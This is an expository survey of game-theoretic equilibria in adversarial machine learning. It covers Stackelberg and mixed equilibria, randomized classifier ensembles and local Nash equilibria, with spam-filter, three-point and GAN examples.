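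*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) studies a zero-sum game in which both players directly choose probability distributions over a finite set, with penalties based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If both penalties have positive strength, the game has exactly one Stackelberg equilibrium, with an explicit formula. The result doesn't extend to a game over network weights, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average the probabilities they output.

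### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is NP-hard in general. For ReLU networks, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an attack on a given input can succeed is NP-complete. They build networks that compute logical formulas, so that a successful attack on a network corresponds to a solution of its formula.

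Training the network is probably even harder than attacking it. The attacker has to determine whether some altered input fools the network, while the learner has to determine whether some choice of weights prevents every altered input from doing so. Marro and Lombardi show that the learner's problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, even for a single input. If a standard conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can solve it, even with instant answers to NP problems.

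These are worst-case results about networks built for the proof. They also rely on a rule about which weights are valid, because a network with all weights at zero gives every input the same label and is trivially robust. In practice, the attacker's half of the problem can be much easier. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR10, Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven ordinary attacks with exact solutions. On average, the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest successful attack by only 2% to 5%. The learner's half has no comparable check, because nobody can compute the best weights of even a modest network.

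### When the adversary is indifferent

In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which best response the adversary picks, because they all give the learner the same loss. In other games, the adversary's choice can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

Suppose an email provider gives weight w to a trust mark, and a sender puts the mark on a share a of its messages. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The sender gains w·a. The provider's loss is w + 1 − a, because it dislikes both relying on the mark and receiving unmarked mail. If w is positive, however small, the sender marks every message and the provider's loss is w. If w = 0, the sender's gain is zero for every a, so every a is a best response.

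Under optimistic tie-breaking, the sender picks the best response that gives the provider the lowest loss. At w = 0 the sender marks everything and the provider's loss is 0, so this pair of actions is the equilibrium. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the sender picks the best response that gives the provider the highest loss. The provider's loss is then 1 at w = 0, 0.01 at w = 0.01, and smaller still at w = 0.001. There is no best weight, so no pessimistic equilibrium exists, even though both loss functions are continuous and both action sets are compact.

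Continuity and compactness guarantee that an optimistic equilibrium exists, because the pairs in which the follower plays a best response form a compact set, and the leader's cost has a minimum on it. Two recent existence results use the conditions in this way. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) has a leader who corrupts training data and a follower who trains a network on it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) covers strategic classification, in which people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. Neither game is zero-sum in general, so continuity and compactness are enough only if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

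For spam, the pessimistic version is the more natural one, because a sender has no reason to do the provider a favour. Brückner and Scheffer use it but avoid the difficulty, since their sender has only one best response in terms of features. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the assumptions that guarantee this. Their adversary generates each feature of a message from a random number z between 0 and 1 as

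½(tanh(α(z − β)) + 1),

and controls α and β. The formula is a smooth stand-in for a yes-or-no feature.

An adversary who generates one message provably never has a unique best response, because replacing α by −α and β by 2z − β gives the same result. With z = 0.5, for instance, the pairs (2, 0.2) and (−2, 0.8) produce the same feature. These ties are as harmless as exchanged hidden units, since the learner faces the same message either way. Only ties between different messages, as with the trust mark, can remove the equilibrium.

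Benfield and colleagues derive equations that a locally optimal model must satisfy under further conditions, and search for a solution numerically. They don't prove that their game has an equilibrium. On spam and fake reviews, their models predicted later data more accurately than those of Brückner and Scheffer. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) also takes a pessimistic approach to spam, using four public email collections. A learner can often do without an exact equilibrium. In the trust-mark game, for example, a weight of 0.01 gives the provider a loss only 0.01 above the unreachable ideal.

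## Mixed equilibria: randomizing over networks and over attacks

A zero-sum game between a learner who chooses a neural network and an attacker may have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one in mixed strategies if the loss is continuous and both players choose from compact sets. In a mixed equilibrium, the learner draws a network at random for each prediction, and the attacker may choose its changes at random too. Training normally returns a single network, so the result's practical value depends on how much the learner gains by randomizing and on whether one network can replace a distribution over networks.

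### Glicksberg's theorem

The mathematician Irving Glicksberg proved the existence result in 1952. Let the learner draw w from a distribution μ while the adversary independently draws a from a distribution ν. The expected loss is

F(μ,ν) = E[f(w,a)].

If the learner flips a fair coin to choose between two distributions μ and μ′, its expected loss is the average of the two losses:

F(½μ + ½μ′, ν) = ½F(μ,ν) + ½F(μ′,ν).

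The same is true for other odds and for the adversary. F is therefore linear in each player's distribution, as in the game with two filters, even if f is nonconvex-nonconcave. The distributions on a compact set form a compact convex set under the usual notion of closeness, so Sion's theorem applies and the duality gap is zero.

In the game f(w,a) = sin(w + a), the gap in pure strategies was 2. Let both players choose from the numbers between 0 and 2π. If the learner picks 0 or π with equal probability, its expected loss is

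½ sin(a) + ½ sin(a + π) = 0

for every a. The adversary can hold the expected loss at 0 in the same way, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

Glicksberg's theorem also covers discontinuous losses, as long as all the jumps go in the same direction. Without such a condition, a game may have no value, even in mixed strategies.

### An example with three points

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates randomization with three points on a line. Half of the data lies at 0, with label −1. A quarter lies at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with label +1. The adversary can move each point by at most 1.

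The learner has two classifiers, with scores −x − ½ (left) and x − ½ (right), and a positive score means the label +1. The left classifier therefore gives the label +1 only to points below −½, and the right classifier only to points above ½. On the unaltered data, the left classifier misclassifies only the rightmost point and the right classifier only the leftmost, so each has an error rate of ¼.

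Against either classifier alone, the adversary can raise the error rate to 1. It moves both outer points to 0, where both classifiers output −1, and moves the point at 0 to the side where that classifier outputs +1. If the learner instead flips a coin between the classifiers, the error rate falls to ¾, because no position makes both classifiers misclassify the middle point and the adversary has to guess which side to use.

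The table gives the error rates when the outer points move to 0.

| | Middle point moves left | Middle point moves right | Attacker flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | ½ | ¾ |
| Right classifier | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| Learner flips a coin | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ |

The attacker has to randomize too, or there is no equilibrium. If it always moved the middle point to the right, the learner would switch to the left classifier and cut the error rate to ½. When both players choose by coin flip, neither can gain by changing strategy.

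But the learner benefits from randomizing here only because it has so few classifiers. A classifier that always answers −1 would have an error rate of ½ under every attack. If the attacker moves all the points to 0, half the points there have each label, so no classifier can have an error rate below ½. These two pure strategies form a Nash equilibrium with a lower error rate than the coin flip.

### A theorem for classifiers under attack

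Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero in a general version of this game. The learner chooses a distribution over model parameters. The adversary chooses a new data distribution that it can produce by moving each input at most a fixed distance without changing its label. It may move copies of the same input to different places, which amounts to randomizing.

The theorem requires the loss to be bounded, nonnegative and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that the loss takes the higher value at a jump. For a network with continuous activation functions, the error count meets these conditions if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Closed balls in the input space must be compact, as they are for images with a finite number of pixels. The set of model parameters doesn't have to be compact.

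Under these conditions the adversary always has an optimal distribution, but the learner may only be able to approach the infimum (greatest lower bound) of its loss under attack, without reaching it. The theorem therefore guarantees, for every tolerance δ > 0, an approximate equilibrium in which the learner's loss under attack is within δ of the infimum.

The spam filter with one unbounded weight, whose robust loss was log(1 + e^(−0.7w)), shows why. The weight w = 10 gives an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.001, but no exact equilibrium exists, even when we randomize over weights.

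An exact equilibrium exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that it takes the lower value at a jump. A continuous loss on bounded weights meets both conditions, but the error count generally doesn't. An exact equilibrium also exists when the learner mixes a finite number of fixed classifiers, since it only chooses their probabilities.

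The attacker gains nothing by randomizing against a fixed distribution over networks, because some single change to each input does at least as well. If the attacker's altered data are fixed instead, the learner can match any mixture with a single network, or come arbitrarily close. The most the learner can gain by randomizing is therefore the duality gap of the game in which it must choose one network.

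### When one classifier is enough

If there are two labels and the learner can use any classifier, it doesn't need to randomize. Frank and Niles-Weed prove in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) that a best classifier exists for a range of surrogate losses and that the order of moves makes no difference. Surrogate losses are continuous substitutes for the error count.

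*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) extends this to the error rate itself. The proof uses a surrogate loss that is never below the error count. On the adversary's optimal data distribution, the lowest possible surrogate loss equals the lowest possible error rate. The classifier that is optimal for the surrogate loss reaches this same value under attack. Its error rate under attack is at most its surrogate loss and at least the lowest possible error rate on that distribution, so it equals that value too.

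The reason is easier to see with a finite sample. Let gᵢ be the probability that the learner labels point i correctly under the worst attack. If the adversary can move points with different labels to the same place, the learner's probabilities for those labels add up to at most 1 there, so the gᵢ of those points add up to at most 1. The learner maximizes the average of the gᵢ under these constraints. With two labels, each constraint involves one point of each label, and a linear problem of this form has an optimal solution in which every gᵢ is 0 or 1. A single classifier can achieve this solution.

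This can fail with three labels. Put three equally common points at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, give each a different label, and let the adversary move each point by at most 1. The adversary can move any two points to the midpoint of the side between them, but can't bring all three together. A single classifier must choose one label at each midpoint, so the adversary can make it misclassify at least two of the three points, and its error rate is at least ⅔. A learner who chooses at each midpoint between the labels of the two points that can reach it, with equal probability, has an error rate of ½. All three gᵢ are then ½, and no solution has a higher average.

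When the data distribution is continuous, a classifier has to be regular enough (measurable) for its error rate to be defined. The natural formula for the best classifier may not be measurable when the adversary faces a hard cap on distance. In *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023), García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim replace the cap with a sequence of continuous penalties that approach it from below, solve each of those problems, and take a limit of the resulting classifiers. This difficulty doesn't arise with a finite sample.

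*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the calculation to convex losses such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. On a finite sample, the lowest possible robust loss can be found by solving a convex problem of finite size. No network or mixture of networks can have a lower robust loss, whatever the architecture. If a trained network's robust loss is close to this bound, randomizing can reduce it only slightly.

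*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of the best single two-label classifier under attack with that of the best classifier for unaltered data. If the adversary can move inputs by a distance ε, the two boundaries differ by at most a constant multiple of ε when the original boundary is smooth, or of √ε when it has corners. The result requires some regularity conditions on the data and a classifier whose decision boundary can take any shape.

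### Attacks that have a price

Randomizing can help even with two labels if the attacker is penalized for each change. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, start with an attacker who faces no penalty. Suppose the two classes form two bell curves on a line, with the learner's boundary halfway between them. The attacker can move every point as far as possible toward the boundary, even points it can't get across. The halfway boundary is still the learner's best response, so this is a pure equilibrium.

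Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as an artefact of attacks that carry no penalty, and add a penalty λ between 0 and 1 for each point moved. The attacker then moves only points that it can get across the boundary. It moves spam from just inside the spam region into the legitimate region, leaving behind a strip that contains only legitimate mail. The learner would then prefer to label that strip legitimate, which gives the attacker a reason to change its attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists in this game, or in a version where the penalty depends on the distance moved.

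They conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. A best deterministic classifier may still exist, because the game may have a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Their second theorem shows that for any given classifier, some mixture beats it. In this mixture, the learner uses the given classifier with probability α and otherwise uses the best response to the optimal attack on that classifier. The proof requires α to be below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

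Let λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9. An attack that fools the first classifier used to gain the attacker 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per point, and it now gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Fooling only the second classifier gains 0.1, less than the penalty of 0.2, so the attacker does not attack points where only that classifier is vulnerable. As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1, and the guaranteed improvement disappears. This agrees with Frank and Niles-Weed's result that a single classifier is enough when changes carry no penalty.

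### How much mixtures have gained

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method. They trained one network by adversarial training and a second by ordinary training on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the second network for one prediction in five. On CIFAR-10, it was 55% accurate under a PGD attack and 80% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 42% and 83% for adversarial training alone.

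The 55% figure is probably too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as easy to fool as the adversarially trained one in the comparison, it still classifies 42% of the images correctly. Even if the second network never made a mistake, the mixture's accuracy would be at most 0.8 · 42% + 0.2 · 100% = 53.6%. For the stronger version of another attack, the same calculation gives at most 48%, while the reported accuracy was 53%. The attacks in the experiment must have missed changes to the images that an attack on the first network alone would have found.

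*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes this kind of failure. It calls an attack method inconsistent if, for an input that all the classifiers label correctly, the method finds no allowed change that fools any of them even though one exists. Tests with such an attack overestimate robustness.

A gradient attack can fail in the three-point example. Pinot and colleagues recommend averaging the classifiers' scores when computing an attack on a mixture. Here the scores −x − ½ and x − ½ average to −½ for every x, so the slope is zero and an attack that follows it never moves the middle point, although moving that point to either side would fool the learner half the time.

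Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain with a different attack. They trained up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, alternating between updating the networks and updating their probabilities. The training attack took ten PGD steps against the current mixture. For the final test, they adapted AutoPGD, an automated version of PGD, to mixtures and ran it for 100 steps with five restarts. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than 1%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

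Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues made only two runs of each set-up and kept the better one, and they say that the amount of computation required makes precise conclusions difficult. They also ran a test that needed less computation, using ten random linear classifiers on two-dimensional data. One class formed a single cluster, and the other formed two clusters centred 3 units to either side of it. The best mixture beat the best single classifier only when the attacker could move points by more than 2 units.

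How much two networks gain from mixing depends on whether the same changes fool both. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) defines, for each classifier and input, the set of changes that cause an error. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two networks' error rates under attack, and let D be the share of inputs where the attacker can fool either network but no single change fools both. An even mixture then has the error rate

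½(R₁ + R₂) − ½D.

It beats the better network only if D exceeds the difference between R₁ and R₂. In the three-point example, R₁ = R₂ = 1 and D = ½, which gives ¾. Meunier and colleagues note that attacks transfer easily from one network to another. That keeps D small and may explain their modest gain.

Training a mixture is also harder than choosing probabilities for fixed networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, point out that Meunier and colleagues' method for training networks has no guarantee of finding an equilibrium. In their own method, each network takes gradient steps, and its probability rises or falls according to its loss on the altered images. The attacker adds random noise to its PGD steps. Xie, Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealized version, run for a time T, approaches a mixed equilibrium at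 a rate of 1/T. This version takes infinitely small steps and tracks a distribution over weights, while the actual program takes finite steps and keeps a fixed number of networks.

### Randomizing within a fixed family

Restricting the players to distributions of a given shape is another way to make randomization manageable. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) does this for the prediction games of Brückner and colleagues, which need not be zero-sum. Each player chooses the parameters of a distribution, such as its centre, and then draws an action from it.

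This loses the linearity that Glicksberg's theorem relies on. Averaging the parameters of a bell curve centred at 0 and one centred at 4 gives a bell curve centred at 2, which is different from a coin flip between the original two. The existence theorem of Rota Bulò and colleagues therefore still requires each player's expected cost to be continuous and quasi-convex in that player's own parameters, meaning that along any line segment the cost never rises above the higher of its two end values. They prove uniqueness by again applying Rosen's condition, this time to the expected costs.

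The game f(w,a) = |a − w| fails the quasi-convexity test. Suppose the learner plays w = 0 and the adversary draws a uniformly from [c − 0.1, c + 0.1]. The adversary's expected cost is −0.5 at c = ±0.5 but rises to −0.05 at the midpoint, c = 0. Adding a little noise to each player's action doesn't restore the equilibrium, because the adversary still prefers whichever end of the range is farther from the learner.

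In experiments on handwritten digits, spam and PDF malware, Rota Bulò and colleagues' randomized training improved the trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false alarms. Their learner was a support vector machine, so the results don't directly measure how randomizing affects a deep network.

### One network in place of a distribution

Adversarial training tries to minimize φ(w) over single networks, so practitioners deploy one network rather than the distribution over networks in a mixed equilibrium. Sometimes, though, a single network can replace that distribution.

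Because cross-entropy is convex in the network's output, averaging the outputs of several networks never gives a higher loss, for any attack, than the expected loss of drawing one of them at random. This guarantee does not hold for error rates. In the three-point example, averaging the scores gives a classifier that always predicts −1, with an error rate of ½ instead of ¾. In the triangle example, any single classifier does worse than the coin flips.

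In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) use the fact that a larger network can contain several smaller ones. One network with about K times as many weights can run K networks side by side and average their outputs. A network that receives random numbers as input can also produce random actions, and a larger one can closely imitate a random choice among several smaller ones.

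The theorem applies to zero-sum games whose payoff is linear in the function or distribution that each player's network represents. In such a game, a small mixture of networks comes close to an equilibrium, and one larger network can represent that mixture. So there is a pair of networks, each with p weights, for which neither player can lose more than about ε to an opponent that uses a much smaller network. The proof also assumes bounded weights and a payoff that doesn't change too abruptly. A network that represents a distribution must use ReLUs and take a single random number as input.

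The guarantee is weak for networks of ordinary size. The opponent's network can have roughly ε√p weights, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. For p = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about ten weights. An opponent with an equally large network could still win by much more than ε.

Gidel and colleagues trained two networks to play Colonel Blotto, a game where each side divides its troops among several battlefields. With three battlefields, gradient descent ascent produced randomized strategies that a best-responding opponent could exploit less and less as training went on. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to adversarial training with cross-entropy, because cross-entropy isn't linear in the network's output. Gidel and colleagues say Stackelberg equilibria may be meaningful for adversarial training.

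A learner can also start with a randomized classifier and remove the randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes a set of random draws in advance and lets the resulting classifiers vote on each input. If the number of draws is large enough compared with the logarithm of the number of the adversary's options, the vote's loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to the original classifier's. But the vote is a pure strategy, which the attacker can study, so its error rate in the triangle example is still at least ⅔.

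### A theorem applied to trained networks

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies Glicksberg's theorem to the training of two models that can read both images and text. One model, the Challenger, writes a true claim about an image and then a false one that differs only slightly. The other, the Solver, has to decide whether each claim is true. The paper treats the training as a zero-sum game and assumes compact parameter sets and a continuous payoff. Under these assumptions, the game has a mixed equilibrium.

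Their proof then states that

max over θ of min over φ of V(θ,φ) = min over φ of max over θ of V(θ,φ),

where θ and φ are the parameters of the two models and V is the Solver's payoff. This doesn't follow, because the theorem closes the gap for distributions over parameters and the equation is about single parameter vectors. The game sin(w + a) meets all their assumptions and has a gap of 2. Each model does choose its words at random, but that makes it only one of the distributions over text that a mixture of models could produce.

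Qiu and colleagues justify compactness by saying that training uses weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Together these can keep the weights bounded during training, but they don't bound the alternatives a player could switch to. The learner could impose that bound directly.

The larger problem is that Qiu and colleagues infer from the existence of an equilibrium that training is stable. Glicksberg's theorem does not imply that gradient updates approach an equilibrium or stay near one. The Solver's accuracy levelled off at about 65% after 2,000 training steps, but either model might still gain by switching to a best response. To rule this out, they would have to estimate the pair's exploitability, for example by training a new Challenger against the final Solver and a new Solver against the final Challenger.

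## Local Nash equilibrium

A pair of actions is a local Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by making a small change to its own action. This is much easier to check than exploitability, because it depends only on the loss near the current point. But even a smooth loss may have no local Nash equilibrium. Researchers who examined trained image generators mostly found that training had stopped at a point that was not a local Nash equilibrium.

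### Definition and tests

Jin and colleagues call (w\*, a\*) a local Nash equilibrium if there is some distance δ > 0 such that

f(w\*, a) ≤ f(w\*, a\*) ≤ f(w, a\*)

for every w within δ of w\* and every a within δ of a\*. The equilibrium is strict if any small deviation makes the player who deviates worse off. Every Nash equilibrium is also a local one, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose

f(w,a) = w² + 12a² − 4a³ − 3a⁴.

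At w = 0 and a = 1 the loss is 5, and no small change helps either player. The adversary could still raise the loss to 32 by switching to a = −2.

If both actions can vary in every direction, the gradients in w and in a are both zero at a local Nash equilibrium. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how the loss curves in different directions. At a local Nash equilibrium, the Hessian in w has no negative eigenvalues, since otherwise the learner could lower the loss by changing w slightly, and the Hessian in a has no positive ones. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the gradients are zero, the eigenvalues in w are all positive, and the eigenvalues in a are all negative, then the pair is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

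When some eigenvalues are zero, the tests may not settle the matter. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, give the example

f(w,a) = wa − a³/3, with a between −2 and 2.

Both gradients are zero only at (0, 0), where the second derivatives in w and in a are also zero, so this point satisfies both necessary conditions. But f(0,a) = −a³/3, so the adversary gains by making a slightly negative. The game therefore has no local Nash equilibrium, though it does have a Stackelberg equilibrium at w = 1, where the robust loss is ⅔, compared with 8/3 at w = 0.

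### Why sin(w + a) has no local equilibrium

In the game f(w,a) = sin(w + a), the learner chooses any real number w to minimize the loss, and the adversary chooses any real number a to maximize it. A local Nash equilibrium requires the slopes in w and a to be zero. Both slopes are cos(w + a), which is zero only where the sine is 1 or −1. The learner can lower the loss by changing w slightly in either direction where the sine is 1, and the adversary can raise it by changing a slightly in either direction where the sine is −1. The game therefore has no local Nash equilibrium. Its duality gap of 2 had already ruled out a global one.

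The same conflict arises whenever the loss depends only on w + a, for example when the adversary shifts a message's score and the learner shifts the filter's threshold. At a local Nash equilibrium, w + a would have to be both a local minimum and a local maximum of the loss, which is possible only where the loss is constant.

### Limits on the adversary

In adversarial training, the most damaging change usually lies on the boundary of the allowed set, where the adversary can't move in every direction. For the earlier spam message with one feature equal to 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w(1 + a))), with a between −0.3 and 0.3. When w = 1, the adversary's best action is a = −0.3, but it fails both tests for an unrestricted action because the slope in a is −0.33 and the second derivative is 0.22.

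For a convex set of allowed actions, Ostrovskii and his co-authors replace the zero gradient with an inequality:

∇ₐf(w\*, a\*) · (a − a\*) ≤ 0 for every allowed a.

It means no allowed direction has an upward slope. Inside the set, this requires a zero gradient. On the boundary of a round ball, the gradient may also point straight outward. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the slope must be zero or positive for a pixel at its upper limit, zero or negative for one at its lower limit, and zero for one in between. PGD doesn't move from such a point, because the projection undoes every step that would take a pixel past its limit.

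Curvature still matters on a round ball, because the adversary can slide along the boundary. Let the ball have radius ε and its centre at zero, and let v be a direction of length 1 at right angles to a\*. Sliding along v also bends the path inward, against the slope. A local maximum on the boundary therefore requires

v · Hₐv ≤ ‖∇ₐf‖/ε

for every such v, where Hₐ is the Hessian in a. If the gradient points outward and the inequality is strict, a\* is a strict local maximum. The smaller the ball, the more upward curvature this condition allows.

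*Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a boundary test that uses only the gradients. On a round ball, this test can accept a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium. Suppose f = w + a₁ + a₂², with w between 0 and 1 and the adversary in a disc of radius 1. The test accepts w = 0 and a = (1, 0), where the loss is 1, but the nearby action (0.96, 0.28), also in the disc, raises the loss to 1.04. With separate limits on each pixel, the gradient is enough if every pixel is at a limit and every slope points strictly outward.

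Limits on the players' choices can also create local equilibria. If both players of the sine game must choose numbers from 0 to 2π, then w = 0 and a = 2π is a strict local Nash equilibrium with a loss of 0. The learner can only increase w, and a small increase raises the loss. The adversary can only decrease a, and a small decrease lowers the loss. With a larger move, the learner alone could lower the loss to −1, or the adversary alone could raise it to 1.

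### Differential Nash equilibria

Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, call a point that passes the sufficient test a differential Nash equilibrium. Their definition covers games that are not zero-sum and requires each player's cost to have zero gradient and only positive curvature in that player's own action. They prove that every such point is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

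Other equilibria may still lie arbitrarily close to a differential Nash equilibrium. In their example, two people heat adjoining rooms to levels u and v, at costs of ½u² − uv and ½v² − uv. Each person's best response is to match the other, so every pair with u = v is a differential Nash equilibrium. Adding a term εu to the first person's cost removes all of these equilibria for any nonzero ε, however small, because the first person's best response becomes u = v − ε while the second's is still v = u.

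Ratliff and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the pseudo-Jacobian G, the matrix in Rosen's uniqueness condition, to be invertible. The equilibrium is then isolated, and a small smooth change in the costs moves it only slightly.

Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) show in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* that G is always invertible at a differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The off-diagonal blocks of G cancel in s·Gs, which leaves the curvature in w minus the curvature in a, and this difference is positive. They also prove that in almost all smooth zero-sum games, every local Nash equilibrium is a differential one. The game f = wa is an exception, with an equilibrium at (0, 0) where both players' Hessians are zero. Subtracting ½εw² from f removes this equilibrium.

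### Flat directions in a network's loss

Neural networks are also exceptions, because different weights can represent the same function. If the learner multiplies the weights coming into a ReLU unit by any positive factor and divides the weights going out by the same factor, the network's output doesn't change. The loss is therefore constant along a curve through the current weights, so the minimum is not strict and the Hessian in w has a zero eigenvalue.

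A network with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² illustrates this. At (1, 1), the Hessian of the loss has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve w₁w₂ = 1 at that point.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, state that every continuous symmetry of the loss gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue wherever the gradient is zero. Swapping two hidden units doesn't produce a zero eigenvalue, because it jumps from one set of weights to another. In a ReLU network with 410,880 weights that they trained on CIFAR-10, only about 900 directions were sharply curved, and nearly all the rest lay close to directions that would be flat if the ReLUs were removed.

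This doesn't contradict Mazumdar and Ratliff's theorem. An arbitrary small change to f would break the symmetry, but changing the training data or the loss on the network's output doesn't.

Weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry. Adding 0.1(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss of the two-weight network moves the minimum to w₁ = w₂ = 0.95 and changes the eigenvalues to 3.6 and 0.4, so the minimum becomes strict. But in a large network, many eigenvalues may still be close to zero. A calculation can then reveal a clearly negative eigenvalue, but can hardly rule out slightly negative ones.

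Singular Hessians also cause problems for algorithms. Gupta and colleagues designed a second-order method that, if it converges, reaches only strict local Nash equilibria. They assume that both players' Hessians are invertible wherever the gradients are zero, but unregularized ReLU networks violate this assumption.

### Arguments for and against the concept

Ratliff and colleagues defend local equilibria on practical grounds. Many players look only for small improvements, and checking whether a point is a global equilibrium in a non-convex game is generally intractable. The derivative tests for a local equilibrium need information from only that point. Local equilibrium also suits players who move simultaneously, such as a provider and a spammer who each make small adjustments without seeing the other's latest version.

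Jin and colleagues object that adversarial training isn't a simultaneous game, because the adversary attacks a network that the learner has already chosen. A local Nash equilibrium compares the learner's alternatives against a fixed attack, although a real adversary would adjust the attack to the new weights. Take

f(w,a) = −½w² + 2wa − a².

The point (0, 0) isn't a local Nash equilibrium, because with a held fixed, the learner can lower the loss by moving w in either direction. But the adversary's best response to any w is a = w, which makes the loss ½w², so the learner's best choice is still w = 0. Ostrovskii and his co-authors make the related argument that in most applications the practical goal is to minimize φ, not to find a local Nash equilibrium.

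A local Nash equilibrium, where one exists, arguably also suits sequential play. Jin and colleagues prove that it is always a local minimax point, their local counterpart of a Stackelberg equilibrium. This argument doesn't apply to games with no local Nash equilibrium, such as the one above.

A second objection is that an adversary limited to tiny deviations is weaker than a real attacker, as in the first example, where the loss could jump from 5 to 32. Even the small per-pixel limits used in adversarial training can leave a large set of perturbations to search, so a local maximum may not be close to the global one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing each by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4. The learner can partly address this by running PGD from many random starting points to look for better attacks across the whole allowed set, but the check on its own alternatives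 remains local.

### Measurements on trained networks

Most of the evidence comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is like the learner in a prediction game because it has to do well against a discriminator that adapts to it.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained two kinds of GAN on three datasets: simple one-dimensional data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final gradients were small, so training had come close to a stationary point. They then computed the largest-magnitude eigenvalues of the Hessian of each player's own loss. A clearly negative eigenvalue for either player rules out a local Nash equilibrium. The generator had such eigenvalues in every case,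 and the discriminator also had them in one of the CIFAR-10 runs. The generators still performed well, and Berard and colleagues question whether a local Nash equilibrium is needed.

Training can converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium because each player responds to the other. Suppose the learner chooses w to minimize f = −½w² + 2wa − a² and the adversary chooses a to maximize it. Gradient descent-ascent with small steps converges to (0, 0), although the learner could lower the loss there if a stayed fixed. When w moves away from zero, a moves in the same direction, and the 2wa term then pushes w back.

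Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested this by training three kinds of GAN on two image collections for 200,000 generator steps, then fixing the discriminator and training the generator for 10,000 more. In all six experiments, the generator's objective fell rapidly and its images deteriorated. At a local Nash equilibrium, small changes to the generator could not have lowered the objective. Unfinished training could also explain the fall, so the Hessian measurements are stronger evidence. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reported negative eigenvalues for generators that produced realistic images of digits and faces.

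Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that some GANs have no local Nash equilibrium. In one example, the real data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce. The best discriminator gives higher scores to points far from the centre, where generated data are too rare. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting all its output to one side.

They propose a proximal equilibrium instead. It lets the discriminator respond to a possible change in the generator, but with a penalty that grows with the distance the discriminator moves. With a very heavy penalty, the discriminator hardly moves, as in a Nash equilibrium, and with a very light one, it responds almost freely, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

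Measurements on classifiers are less conclusive. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) examined networks trained without an adversary. Two networks with over 99% accuracy had almost no negative eigenvalues and many near zero. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet to between 70% and 80% accuracy still had many negative eigenvalues, so even ordinary training doesn't always end at a local minimum.

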